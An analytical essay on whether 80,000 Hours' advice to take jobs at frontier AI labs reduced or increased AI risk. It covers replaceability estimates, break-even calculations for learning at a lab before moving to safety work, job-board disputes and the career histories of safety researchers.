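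A publicist's effect on the risk depends almost entirely on the lab and what it wants to publicise. Explaining a dangerous test result to the public might be useful, whereas creating excitement about a new product would bring in more money and competitors. A junior publicist would have little say in which of these they did, and repeating the company's case all day would make them more likely to believe it. The skills may be more useful afterwards than they seemed in 2022, when one respondent thought hyping a lab's results taught people little they could use on a safety project. By 2026, Todd was telling 80,000 Hours that organisations it considered impactful were very short of people who could do communications.

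### The reviews of 2023 and 2024

In June 2023, 80,000 Hours published Hilton's review of lab jobs. He thought a job at a top lab might be "an excellent way to build career capital", and that for people early in their careers this usually mattered more than the direct effect of their work. He also thought advancing capabilities in general was "probably harmful", because it left less time to deal with the risks.

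Hilton reconciled these views by noting that capabilities jobs vary. He thought that many of them, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do some good. He guessed that 80,000 Hours was right to sometimes recommend jobs that could be harmful in this way, but said staff "could easily change our minds". He could not tell how the jobs fitted the organisation's own test for harmful work, partly because a careful leading lab might be crucial to preventing a catastrophe, and many moral views treat failing to prevent a catastrophe as about as bad as causing it.

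The review was more useful for judging a role than for judging a lab. Hilton thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety", but he would not recommend one over another. The people he consulted had strong opinions on this and disagreed with each other. He told readers to work out for themselves whether a company was a force for good.

He also explained that someone who argues badly for caution at a lab may accidentally do harm by convincing colleagues that the case for it is weak.

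Koehler rewrote the review in August 2024, adding more guidance on judging the labs. By then OpenAI's board had fired Altman and lost the resulting struggle. Several senior safety staff had left, reportedly because their team never got the computing power OpenAI had publicly promised it. The company had also used financial pressure to make departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it. Koehler described these events and advised readers to look at costly decisions, such as large expenditures and corporate deals, instead of relying on what employees said. She thought most employees would be honest, but that they worked there because they believed in the company.

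Koehler also cited scores from AI Lab Watch, a site that compares how companies handle extreme risks. Anthropic scored highest, then OpenAI and DeepMind, with Meta and Microsoft far behind. In a footnote, she disclosed that Karnofsky, who co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. That connection is relevant to 80,000 Hours' judgements of Anthropic, although this ranking came from outside the organisation.

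The default advice on ordinary jobs also changed. In 2023, Hilton was willing to assume that many junior capabilities jobs were harmless. Koehler later thought that the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies, including those in sales, design and human resources, probably sped up progress towards dangerous systems. She recommended avoiding them unless the reader trusted the company enough to "feel awesome" about helping it succeed.

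Koehler also distinguished between kinds of technical work, as the survey respondent with the six questions had. She thought that training larger models on more data did the most to bring powerful AI closer. She thought adapting finished models and building products on them did less, although good products attract investment that pays for the next round of training. She considered it a reasonable rule of thumb, with exceptions, to avoid work that mainly speeds up AI.

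Koehler thought that jobs in safety research, governance and security were probably among the most valuable anywhere, even at a company that was making the world more dangerous overall, because staff could work with the strongest models and the people building them. She still considered lab jobs among the best sources of career capital for AI safety, but listed more drawbacks than Hilton had. For example, a government or an independent testing group might distrust someone who still owned shares in a lab, and pay that rises with tenure can keep people there after they have decided to leave.

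She gave less weight to changing a lab from within. An employee might help form a company's "conscience", but she thought this should be a bonus, not a main reason for joining. She also warned people to notice if their job changed. 80,000 Hours had heard of companies suggesting other roles to applicants for jobs meant to reduce catastrophic risks.

By 2024, people who wanted to reduce the risk also had far more jobs to choose from outside the labs than a few years before, at government AI institutes, think tanks and nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities. A lab job therefore had to be better than before to be the right choice.

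### The dispute over the job board

A list of vacancies can't explain all these conditions the way an article can. According to one critic, people had been complaining privately to 80,000 Hours about the lab jobs on its board since the spring of 2023. In July 2024 another critic publicly asked 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from the board altogether. This critic objected to a job board sending people who knew little about OpenAI to a company that had broken its promises and tried to silence its former staff, but had no objection to long articles that helped people decide.

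The job board's manager agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative, and said he had lost confidence that it would prioritize preventing a catastrophe. But he did not consider a listing an endorsement of the employer. After the news of that spring, he had cut OpenAI's listings to security jobs and direct safety work. He argued that even if OpenAI was reckless, the world was better off if nobody stole its models.

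The critic set the security jobs aside and asked how 80,000 Hours would know if a job with "alignment" in its title was really a capabilities job. They thought it more likely than not that one vacancy then on the board was an example. The manager replied that he relied on teams' descriptions of their own purpose, which he didn't expect to be outright lies. He would reconsider a team that published no relevant safety research within about a year, or that made its stated goal less focused on safety. The critic thought this far too trusting, given what had happened to the computing power OpenAI had promised its safety staff.

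Judging jobs by team works only if the adviser knows what the team does, and the company writes the team's description. The manager's test of published research is sensible, but it takes a year, and a lab may have good reasons not to publish.

Other people questioned who benefited from the listings, arguing that anyone with the experience to do good safety work at OpenAI would already know it was hiring, so the board would mostly influence people who were unsure. Someone suggested a separate section for employers that 80,000 Hours was happy to stand behind. A commenter argued instead that the board should list whatever jobs its staff honestly thought best, with a blunt warning where an employer might be hostile or the work might do harm.

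Nobody had surveyed users about how they understood a listing. The best evidence was still Becker's 2022 list, which supported the critics because Becker had treated every technology job on the board as approved by the movement. Staff changed the wording within about a month. They now said they "post" certain OpenAI jobs rather than "recommend" them, and linked to "concerns about doing harm" at all three leading labs, where they had written of "considerations".

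### The advice in 2026

By March 2026 the warning was much blunter. On its page about OpenAI, 80,000 Hours said it had concerns about the company's safety record and did not recommend "almost any roles" there. The same page listed 30 open roles, all in safety, policy or security. Staff explained that OpenAI might create AGI within the next decade, in which case such work could be extremely important. They invited anyone with an offer from OpenAI to contact them for advice.

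In November 2026 80,000 Hours listed 39 jobs at Anthropic, 28 at Google DeepMind and 28 at OpenAI, and marked all three sets as safety, policy and security roles only. It no longer listed the labs' capabilities jobs, which Bowerman had included for career capital in 2022. Koehler's career review has changed less, and a copy from September 2026 still described the leading companies "as of summer 2024".

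In May 2026, Todd published a rewritten edition of the organisation's career guide, *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*. When Qureshi interviewed him about it on the organisation's podcast, Todd talked mostly about the many kinds of work that could help with AI, including policy, operations and communications.

He said more about the labs to The Cognitive Revolution, beginning, like Koehler, with "it's complicated". He thought much of the disagreement came from how likely people thought a catastrophe was. Those who expect one and think alignment research is hopeless want an indefinite pause and see lab staff as getting in the way. Those who think humanity will probably avoid one, and want to improve the odds, are much keener on lab jobs.

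Todd told people to question their motives if they concluded that their most useful option was a highly paid job at a famous company. He wanted them to have a concrete plan and a reason they had to carry it out at a lab. He thought most people should choose a company whose mission they agree with, because people who don't agree with it tend to leave within a couple of years. But he also found the idea of a top lab with nobody inside who worried about safety frightening.

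He gave career capital less weight than 80,000 Hours once had, because he expected the most important years to come sooner. He suggested that people plan for at least the next five or ten years. A shorter horizon weakens the old argument for learning at a lab. Suppose someone could start useful safety work now, but first spends three years in a non-safety job at a lab. Even if that job does no harm, they would need to become about 8% more productive to make up for the lost time over a 40-year career, 43% over ten years, and 150% over five.

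## Does one more employee speed up dangerous AI?

Spending three years in a non-safety job at a lab does harm beyond the lost time if the work brings dangerous AI closer. Defenders of these jobs argue that it barely does, because someone else would have done the same work anyway and one person among thousands can't change the pace of a field. Both points justify a lower estimate of the harm, but not an estimate of zero. On rough assumptions, an ordinary engineer brings AGI forward by between an hour and two days for each year of work.

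### Who does the work otherwise

Suppose an engineer turns down a job at a lab. If the lab can't find anyone else good enough, it loses all the work the engineer would have done. If it hires the runner-up, it loses only the difference between their work. But the runner-up then gives up some other job, and the effect of that also counts.

Now suppose the engineer takes the job. The runner-up may well join another AI lab, in which case the labs as a group have gained a whole engineer, even though the first lab could easily have filled the post without that engineer. The gain is as small as the difference between the two candidates only if the runner-up leaves AI.

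How much accepting a job adds to the labs depends on where the rejected runner-up goes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance the post would otherwise stay empty and that the runner-up is 80% as productive. Accepting the job then adds 44% of an engineer's output to the labs if rejected runners-up always leave AI, and 72% if half of them go to another lab.

Todd calls this percentage the replaceability factor in Koehler, Todd and colleagues' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (2020), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. It is a person's actual impact divided by the impact they appear to have, so a completely replaceable person scores zero. He said that displaced applicants who care about a problem usually find another way to work on it, so taking a safety job tends to increase the total amount of safety work. By the same reasoning,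 taking a capabilities job tends to increase the total amount of capabilities work.

In 80,000 Hours' 2015 article on replaceability, Todd apologised because the organisation had sometimes suggested that people's direct impact was typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. This is hard to reconcile with his comment under the blog post *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that the organisation had never said a person's net direct impact in a harmful career was zero.

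The 2015 correction was that replaceability shows someone's real effect is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller, and "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm." Todd added that under most moral theories in which more than consequences matter, it is still wrong to shoot someone whom a hitman was about to shoot anyway. He was at least as worried that people had made the opposite mistake and turned down jobs at good organisations because they thought they would make no difference there.

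The correction means that an engineer can't dismiss the harm of a capabilities job at a lab by saying that another applicant would take it. Koehler applied it in 80,000 Hours' 2024 review, arguing that someone who gets an offer is probably better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. She also took the labs' high salaries and fast hiring as signs that a shortage of talent was holding them back.

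Economics gives a rough idea of the size of the factor. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* considers what happens when one more person becomes willing to work in an industry. Pay falls very slightly, so employers create some extra jobs and some other workers leave. In the simplest model:

extra jobs = employers' response to pay ÷ (employers' response + workers' response)

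If labour supply and demand respond equally to wages, each newcomer adds half a job on average. The figure is close to zero where a quota fixes the number of posts, as with British barristers, and probably under a half in banking or consulting, where people can easily move to other industries. It is close to one in very specialised jobs where an employer hires everyone who clears a certain bar. Todd guessed an average of 0.5 in 2020, and gave a range of 0.2 to 0.8 in his comment.

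Programmers can easily move between industries, which suggests a low factor for the labs. But Todd also described a start-up that could employ 1,000 people and has only 50. It might hire everyone who meets its hiring bar for years, as long as most people stay in a job, and during that time a recruit is hardly replaceable. OpenAI, with about 55 staff in 2017, fits this description well. A factor between 0.5 and 1 therefore seems reasonable for a good engineer at a leading lab in this period.

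Even when many people apply for a job, the person hired may be hard to replace. When Open Philanthropy recruited researchers in 2018, more than 100 applicants had very strong CVs, but it gave trials to 12 and hired five. Todd thought that a foundation with billions of dollars would have hired more people if it had found more who were good enough. When a few people are far better than everyone else, a larger pool of applicants can widen the gap between the best candidate and the second best.

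A more recent staffing change at Anthropic also suggests that the labs are short of people. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas 2026), the company moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to other projects, including alignment, in November 2026. If Anthropic could have quickly hired 100 equally good people for alignment, it would have had less reason to take employees from the teams building its next model, though Amodei may also have wanted those teams to slow down.

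### An hour and a half

The respondent to 80,000 Hours' anonymous survey who thought one more person would barely matter estimated that a year of that person's work would bring AGI forward by about an hour and a half. Around 6,000 authors attended the NeurIPS conference in 2021, so the respondent reasoned that one more researcher would increase the field by 1/6,000. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, a year of work by one more researcher saves 1/6,000 of a year.

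The count of 6,000 is a weak point because it leaves out engineers who don't publish and includes many academics whose work has little to do with AGI. Someone training the largest models at a leading lab belongs to a much smaller group. Another respondent to the 80,000 Hours survey thought the field had an "extreme concentration of talent", with top researchers and engineers each responsible for a large share of progress.

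The table repeats the calculation for a lab with 200 technical staff and for a person ten times as productive as the average. The staff count, the productivity multiple and the lab's share of progress are all invented.

| One extra person joins | Average person | Ten times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| A field of 6,000 | 1.5 hours a year | 15 hours a year |
| A lab of 200 that makes a quarter of all progress | 11 hours a year | 4.6 days a year |
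| A lab of 200 that sets the pace alone | 1.8 days a year | 18 days a year |

Multiplying by a replaceability factor of 0.5 halves all of these figures. They also halve if people get in each other's way, so that progress grows only with the square root of the number of staff. Limited computing power reduces them further, because a lab short of chips gains less from an extra engineer.

The right-hand column applies to few people, though nobody knows how many. Todd thought that skill in many fields was distributed very unevenly, and that the best candidate for a job might plausibly have twice the impact of the marginal one. He said that one academic might publish several times as many papers as another on the same salary, and that biomedical researchers had told 80,000 Hours much the same about their own labs. This evidence comes from other fields, and papers are a poor measure of progress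 towards AGI. Still, a twofold difference between the top candidates is much smaller than a tenfold one, and the left-hand column suits most readers of careers advice.

Headcount is a worse guide to one employee's effect now that AI does part of the research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research. Gould and Bostock tested this in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), using a model by forecasters at the AI Futures Project of how AI speeds up its own development. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, more than twice the length of the wait in both cases. If the model is right, an employee who helps AI systems do research may matter more than their share of headcount, one in 6,000 or one in 200,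 would suggest.

The case for safety jobs multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss, and the same method has to apply to the harm from bringing AGI forward, even by an hour and a half. Suppose an extra year before AGI would lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points (another invented figure). Losing an hour and a half then raises the chance by one in six million. In a world of eight billion people, that is equivalent to about 1,300 deaths for each year the person works. Anyone who finds this too speculative should be just as suspicious of the calculation that made safety jobs look worth thousands of lives.

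### When learning first pays

The people who recommended these jobs did not need the harm to be zero. They needed the later safety work to outweigh it. The job breaks even when:

chance of moving to safety × years of safety work × good done per year = years of capabilities work × harm done per year

The chance on the left should be only the increase from taking the job, since some people would have gone into safety anyway. Both the good and the harm should exclude whatever would have happened if someone else had taken the job.

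In the 2022 argument about whether to shun capabilities researchers, Agrippa attributed a version of this calculation to Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI. In Agrippa's account, Ngo thought that getting one safety researcher for every five capabilities researchers would be worth it. The wording was Agrippa's, so the ratio may have been only an illustration. Assuming all six have careers of the same length, the trade is worthwhile only if a year of safety work does more than five times as much good as a year of capabilities work does harm.

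The threshold depends heavily on what people do if they don't move to safety. Suppose six people join a lab, each with a 24-year career ahead, and one moves to safety after four years. If the other five stay, the group does 124 years of capabilities work and 20 years of safety work. To break even, each year of safety work has to do 6.2 times as much good as a year of capabilities work does harm. If the other five leave AI after four years, the group does only 24 years of capabilities work, and the threshold falls to 1.2. The plan is therefore much safer for people who will leave the lab on schedule even if they don't find a safety job.

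Whether safety work clears a threshold of five depends mostly on the relative size of the two fields. This estimate assumes that doubling the safety field would do as much good as doubling the capabilities field would do harm. With 6,000 people in capabilities and an invented figure of 300 in safety, one person makes up 20 times as large a share of the safety field, so a year of safety work does 20 times as much good as a year of capabilities work does harm. That is well above the threshold. But if only 600 people do the work that brings AGI closer, the ratio is two, which is below it.

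Todd and MacAskill's test requires a harmful job to do more than break even. Even their most lenient ratio, between two and five, raises the threshold in Ngo's case from five to between 10 and 25, so a ratio of 20 is no longer clearly enough.

Exceptional talent does not necessarily change this comparison. A person who is ten times as productive in both kinds of work does ten times the harm and later ten times the good, so the break-even point stays the same. Talent matters to the choice if the person is much better at one kind of work than the other, or might never switch to the beneficial work.

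Replaceability also cancels out if safety and capabilities researchers are equally hard to replace, but in 2020 Todd gave a reason to think they weren't. He thought higher pay couldn't quickly fix the shortage of safety researchers, because it can't make people care about making AI safe, and those who really care choose much better research topics. If so, safety researchers are harder to replace, which favours learning at a lab before moving to safety work, but only if the person still cares about safety after several years there.

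Koehler quoted the 1/6,000 estimate in a footnote and wrote that 80,000 Hours staff were wary of this kind of argument because people could use it to justify unethical actions. The staff generally advised readers to try hard to build their skills elsewhere. But she thought it would be too dogmatic to say that nobody may ever do something harmful as part of a plan to do more good.

### What a headcount leaves out

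Employees also affect how fast other companies move. Suppose 20 people build a product so impressive that it draws 60 newcomers into a field of 6,000, an increase of 1%. That is three newcomers for each person on the team, so the indirect effect is three times the direct one. The numbers are invented, but they show why two survey respondents worried so much about publicity. Koehler noted that progress at one company could speed up its rivals through racing, leaks or published results, but could also slow them down because companies compete for the same chips, staff and investors.

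Faster progress now might also mean slower progress later. Koehler's version of the overhang argument concerns computing power rather than spending. The world's supply of computing power could keep growing even if AI research slowed down, so researchers who later caught up would have far more of it to use. On this view, an engineer who speeds up research today does not necessarily shorten the time until dangerous AI by much. OpenAI has also argued for developing and releasing AI quickly so that society can adapt. Koehler thought Altman's plans for large computing-power ventures undermined OpenAI's use of the overhang argument, since they would increase the supply, but she didn't think they refuted the argument.

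Katja Grace reviewed several such arguments for AI Impacts in December 2022. For example, if safety research works best just before AGI, and a lab can delay for only a limited time, it might do better to save the delay until then. She found these arguments plausible but thought that nearly all of them could also support the opposite conclusion, and she knew of no decisive analysis. They are a reason to be less sure that speeding up AI is harmful, but someone who would only take a harmless job can't rely on them.

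The effect also depends on which lab the employee speeds up. Koehler thought that helping an unusually responsible company move faster could reduce the risk if it kept more reckless projects from getting ahead. Grace built a simple model in which the more careful developer shouldn't try to go faster. Two developers divide their effort between safety and speed, and the rival puts everything into speed. Unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and a developer who puts everything into safety is certain to lose the race. But safety research also helps the rival, at half strength. The careful developer should therefore still put everything into safety, because losing to a rival with half-safe AGI is better than winning with unsafe AGI. Grace did not think the model was very good, but she used it to argue that it isn't obvious whether to go faster or slower in such a race, because the answer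 depends on many uncertain numbers.

### Advice to thousands

The respondent who made the 1/6,000 estimate said it did not apply to "big actors, like significant labs or funders." An organisation that advises thousands of people on their careers is closer to a big actor than a single engineer is. If its advice led 300 extra people (another invented number) to take capabilities jobs, they would add 5% to a field of 6,000. On the same assumptions as before, AGI would come 18 days sooner for every year they worked, or nine days sooner with a replaceability factor of 0.5.

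Each of the 300 could truthfully say that their contribution was an hour or so. 80,000 Hours explains why such a small contribution still counts in its article on the economics of replaceability. If 1,000 extra workers change an industry, each has, on average, a thousandth of the total effect, even if adding one more makes no visible difference. Some employers will be at the point where one more applicant changes their plans, and nobody knows in advance which applicant that will be.

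The combined effect doesn't by itself make the advice wrong. If the trade is good for each of 300 people, it should be good for all of them together, because the benefits add up as well as the harms. But the value of each extra safety researcher falls as the field grows, so a trade that was worthwhile for the first 50 people may not be for the last 50. An adviser who misjudges the chance of moving to safety also does more harm than a single engineer who does, because everyone who follows the advice makes the same mistake.

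Advice can also change what people consider normal. Grace pointed out that large groups often coordinate without any agreement, because their members have similar reasons or copy each other. For example, hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, even though it isn't forbidden. She thought that if enough people came to see some AI research as bad, others who had never studied the question might avoid it too. A well-known adviser who lists capabilities jobs as a way to do good encourages people to see that work as acceptable. Counting the people who took the jobs doesn't measure this effect.

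An individual engineer has to guess the chance of moving to safety work, but an adviser can follow up with the people it sent to the labs and count how many moved.

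## Did people who joined move into safety work or change the labs?

80,000 Hours followed up with people it had advised and published counts of those who changed careers. The counts leave little doubt that it moved people into work on AI, but they don't separate safety jobs from other jobs at the labs. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many people moved between the two. A few well-known careers show that people can keep working on safety through several jobs at labs. The evidence that employees changed the labs is weaker. Safety staff at OpenAI won teams and promises of resources, but many of the best known left after disagreeing with its leaders.

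### How many people the advice moved

80,000 Hours said it had advised 100 or more people on technical safety research, several of whom were at leading institutions. Its list of these institutions included DeepMind and OpenAI, but also Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and university centres in Oxford and Berkeley, so as few as one or two of these people might have been at DeepMind or OpenAI.

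Staff gave one-to-one advice to many more people about careers of all kinds:

| Period | One-to-one advice |
|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | 267 people |
| June–December 2017 | 278 people |
| 2018 | 219 people |
| 2020 | 284 calls |
| 2021 | 831 calls |
| 2022 | 1,423 calls |

The figures up to 2018 come from 80,000 Hours' notes to that year's review, and the later ones from a review by 80,000 Hours (2025). Because the service grew fivefold between 2020 and 2022, many of the people it advised in this period would have joined a lab only after 2022, if at all.

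Few of these conversations led to a change that staff scored highly. By the end of 2018, 80,000 Hours had recorded 133 career changes worth 10 points, 20 worth 100 and one worth 1,000 (80,000 Hours, 2019). These covered every field, and one of the 100-point changes was a doctor's move into biological risk, so at most 20 people had made a move to an AI lab that scored 100 points or more. A 10-point change often meant only that someone had roughly a 10% chance of getting a 100-point job, for instance because they had started a graduate degree with AI safety in mind.

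Of the 764 people in the first three rows of the table, nine had made a 100-point change by the time staff wrote the notes. More probably did later, because the score came, on average, over a year after the advice. Staff had also become stricter about whom they encouraged to go into technical AI research, so they recorded fewer moves into it.

The organisation then changed its measures. 80,000 Hours (2020) reported a net gain of 11 "top plan changes" and 188 "criteria-based" ones, and thought it had produced fewer in 2018 or 2019 than in 2017, despite a larger budget. In its 2022 user survey, 1,021 people said 80,000 Hours had increased their impact. Staff counted 266 of them as criteria-based changes, meaning the person had taken a different job or course and there was at least a 30% chance they wouldn't have done so without 80,000 Hours. If the chance was exactly 30% for everyone, 80,000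 Hours caused about 80 of these moves. Staff rated 19 of the cases most impressive and another 69 moderately impressive, again across all fields.

People who had already done well were more likely to hear about the survey. 80,000 Hours advertised it in its newsletter, on its podcast and on social media, but it also emailed people who had told staff that they got a job with its help, and people whose career changes it had already scored. Team leaders wrote personally to users they had helped. Staff also emailed some people whose applications for advice they had turned down. Contacting people it had helped is a sensible way to find successes, but the replies can't be used to calculate a success rate.

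The job board had led to several placements by the end of 2018, including at DeepMind. For 2024, 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found an opportunity through the board, and thought the true number might be up to three times as high. The board listed about 5,500 vacancies in many fields that year, so these placements don't show how many people took the capabilities jobs the board advertised in 2022.

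The job board may also have mattered less than the articles. When staff asked 39 people with a 10-point change in 2018 what had been most important, 21 named online research, 12 one-to-one advice and one the job board. The board was much smaller then, but the answers suggest that critics who wanted to change what readers did had as much reason to worry about the articles as about the board.

### What people would have done otherwise

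Two of the success stories in the 2018 review involved policy work at OpenAI. In one, Cullen, a Harvard law student, had planned to donate from a job in corporate law, or to work on environmental or prison law. An adviser suggested AI policy in 2017 and introduced Cullen to people in the field, which led to an internship and a job offer from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Cullen then intended to join OpenAI as a policy researcher. Cullen and 80,000 Hours both thought this path would have been quite unlikely without the organisation.

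Michael Page was earning to give as a lawyer when he read an article about talent gaps. He went to work for an effective-altruist organisation, then became an adviser on policy and ethics at OpenAI. By the time of the review, he had moved to an AI policy think tank. He estimated that 80,000 Hours had brought him into this kind of work two years earlier than he would have entered it otherwise. If so, 80,000 Hours deserves credit for only two years of his work.

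Page's story fits the advice to spend part of a career at a lab and part elsewhere. But he and Cullen were going into policy, so neither tested the plan of first taking a capabilities job to learn.

80,000 Hours tried to allow for what would have happened anyway by cutting its estimate of a person's extra impact, sometimes by 80% or more and sometimes by 20% or less. The staff member who later ran these evaluations acknowledged that two people often scored the same case differently, and that one person might score it differently on another day. 80,000 Hours' own staff also conducted most of the interviews, which could have encouraged people to give the organisation more credit than it deserved.

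Several advisers can also claim credit for the same move. 80,000 Hours gave the example of someone who needs 49 hours of help from one group and one hour from another before making a change worth 50 units of good. Because the change required both, each group can claim all 50 units, for a total of 100. Likewise, if an engineer would not have joined a lab without an article, a friend and a recruiter, each could be held fully responsible.

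In 2018, 80,000 Hours staff began recording cases in which they had made someone's impact worse. They found five, thought there were probably more, and gave no details in case readers recognised the people. This method would miss the cases that most worried critics of lab jobs, because an engineer who speeds up dangerous AI but believes the job is good for the world would report a success.

### What happened after the first job

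80,000 Hours' career review held up Catherine Olsson, Daniel Ziegler and Chris Olah as examples. Olsson was studying computational models of human vision for a PhD at New York University when she decided to work on AI safety. She went to OpenAI, then Google Brain, then Anthropic, where she worked on interpretability. Ziegler, who had spent six weeks preparing for a job at OpenAI, later moved to Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit.

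Both of them wanted to work on safety before they joined a lab. They kept that aim through several jobs, which is weak evidence against the fear that working at a lab weakens it. Their careers can't show whether people who join to work on capabilities later switch to safety.

Olah is a better example of learning at a lab first. He left university without a degree, taught himself machine learning by doing research, and got an internship at Google Brain. He went on to lead interpretability research at OpenAI and to co-found Anthropic. But Olah was at Google by 2015, when 80,000 Hours had just begun to write about careers in AI risk, so he is unlikely to have gone there on its advice. His career is also unusual, because few people who take an engineering job at a lab will start a new field of research.

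Zac Kenton was doing a PhD in theoretical physics when he came across 80,000 Hours' career guide and decided to switch to AI safety. He worked as a data scientist, and advisers introduced him to safety researchers and helped him plan how to publish in machine learning. He then became a postdoctoral researcher in machine learning at Oxford, and later a safety researcher at DeepMind. He had learned useful skills in a job that did nothing to advance the most powerful models, which supports Olsson's suggestion that people could learn such skills outside the leading labs.

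Successes like these don't show how often the plan works. Suppose 100 people take capabilities jobs intending to move to safety. An adviser could easily find the same three impressive examples whether ten or 90 of them moved. To find the rate, someone would have to list the people when they joined and check on all of them a few years later, including those who had stopped answering emails. The break-even calculation for these jobs depends on this rate, which nobody could give Agrippa in 2022.

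The closest thing to a count comes from MATS, which trains people in alignment research. Among former participants, 49% described themselves as working or interning on alignment or control, 29% as doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% as working or interning on capabilities. Although these figures are self-reported, they are encouraging about people who train for safety from the start. They have little bearing on people whose first job is training a lab's next model.

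One defender of the programme argued that even a much worse result would be acceptable. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and the programme sent 500 people into each field, the ratio would fall from 10 to 1 to 7 to 1. The arithmetic is correct, but a better ratio doesn't necessarily mean less danger, because the 500 extra capabilities researchers would also bring AGI closer. The outcome still depends on how much good each safety researcher does in the time left.

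In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a staff member at Coefficient Giving, the main funder of 80,000 Hours, wrote that surveys and many conversations suggested such work had had "large and predictable effects" on people now working on AI safety. The claim is plausible, and it supports the view that advice and training brought people into the field. But asking only people who now work in safety leaves out anyone who was influenced by the same advice and stayed in capabilities.

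A commenter on *Please don’t criticize EAs who “sell out” to OpenAI and Anthropic*, an EA Forum post from 2023, described meeting a developer from Anthropic at a party during an effective-altruism conference. The developer worked on capabilities and put the chance of doom at 50%, but didn't seem to have thought much about safety. The commenter was describing a single conversation and didn't say how the developer had come to work at Anthropic.

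The post itself defended people on the labs' safety teams, saying they had probably already considered the obvious objections to their jobs. Another commenter doubted this, arguing that a lab can easily label a job "AI safety" when the job's main purpose is to make money. If labs do this often, even a careful count of people who moved to safety teams would be too high.

### OpenAI and the people who left for Anthropic

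At the end of 2020, a group of senior people left OpenAI and then founded Anthropic. This was the first large test of whether safety-minded staff could change a lab. Dario Amodei, who led the group, had predicted in 2017 that people at a leading lab would be able to build safety into the final system, but by the time he left he had decided to try this at a new company.

People outside OpenAI often took the split to mean that its safety staff had given up on the company. Oliver Habryka and another commenter in the tech-jobs thread of April 2022 both had the impression that most or nearly all of the safety team had left. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher (not 80,000 Hours' Benjamin Hilton), disputed this in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, posted on LessWrong in August 2022. He wrote that the main alignment team had seven people at the time of the split, and that four were still at OpenAI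 and none were at Anthropic.

Hilton agreed with the critics on other points. He estimated that OpenAI had roughly 100 researchers working on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. His impression was that only a minority of employees across the company would say they had joined mainly because of the risk to humanity's survival, although some had come to care about it since. He also confirmed that most of OpenAI's interpretability research had stopped after Olah left.

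The two accounts differ partly because they cover different people. Hilton left interpretability out of his figure for the alignment team, and Amodei no longer belonged to that team by 2020 because he was running much of the company's research. OpenAI seems to have lost much of its safety leadership if one includes Amodei, Olah and their close colleagues, but to have kept most of the people who did alignment research day to day. Hilton knew the staff personally, so his figures are better evidence than outsiders' impressions, though he was describing his own employer.

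Hilton's numbers give some support to both sides of the career dispute. The lab's thirty alignment researchers were a large group for a field in which fewer than 100 people had worked directly on safety five years earlier, and the lab paid them and gave them access to its models. He had also seen colleagues become more concerned after joining, the reverse of value drift. But the lab had more than three capabilities researchers for each alignment researcher, so a newcomer who drifted toward the majority's views would have moved away from safety.

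The split is hard to evaluate. It suggests that even very senior staff couldn't change OpenAI as much as they wanted, but also that several years at a lab had not made them stop caring. It also created another leading lab, which was good for the world only if Anthropic's caution has mattered more than the extra competition.

### Whether the community built what it feared

Habryka thought the competition had mattered more. In messages that he and a colleague published as *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), when they closed a shared Berkeley office for people working on existential risk, he wrote that alignment ideas and the effective-altruist and rationalist communities had "played a pretty substantial role" in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He said he would have felt better about a world with none of the three, though he was quite uncertain. He also thought the communities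 had considerably shortened the time until AGI.

He was particularly uneasy about Anthropic. As he described its plan, the company would do a lot of capabilities research to gain influence, then act more responsibly than everyone else when AI became dangerous. He thought this could work, but it depended on trusting Anthropic's leaders. FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, had just collapsed, and he felt only slightly better able to judge the character of Anthropic's leaders than that of FTX's.

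In a list he wrote in October 2022, Habryka also said that people worried about AGI seemed to be responsible for a very large share of the progress towards it. They might be better at such work than the average AI researcher because they thought about AGI all day, or because the movement attracted clever people who were open to strange ideas. If he was right, estimates that treat such a recruit as one average member of a field of 6,000 are too low.

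One commenter replied that saying effective altruism had some part in OpenAI's history was quite different from saying OpenAI would not exist without it. The only connection to DeepMind the commenter could remember was that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had accidentally persuaded one of the company's founders to work on AGI. Habryka acknowledged that he might be biased, since he felt alienated as the people around him became more professional and might have been looking for reasons to disapprove of them.

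Even if Habryka was right about the three labs, careers advice wouldn't deserve most of the blame. DeepMind opened five years before 80,000 Hours wrote about jobs in AI risk, and OpenAI opened the same year as that writing. The charge is more plausible for Anthropic, whose founders included people who had joined OpenAI to work on safety, but Amodei had taken that job before 80,000 Hours named OpenAI as a good place to work. The advice could have done more to help the labs grow than to get them started.

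Habryka also complained about safety research itself. He guessed that learning from human feedback, the method Amodei had described in 2017, had removed an obstacle to selling AI products and caused a huge rise in investment. Ziegler had worked on applying the method to language models at OpenAI, which later used it to train ChatGPT. Safety researchers clearly changed what the labs built, but people dispute whether they made it safer.

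### After 2022

When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and within days he was chief executive again. Employees could evidently force a lab to reverse a major decision. But they used that power against a board whose legal duty was to OpenAI's mission and not to its investors. Many of them stood to make money from a share sale that Altman's departure had put in doubt, so their choice doesn't tell us much about what they thought of safety.

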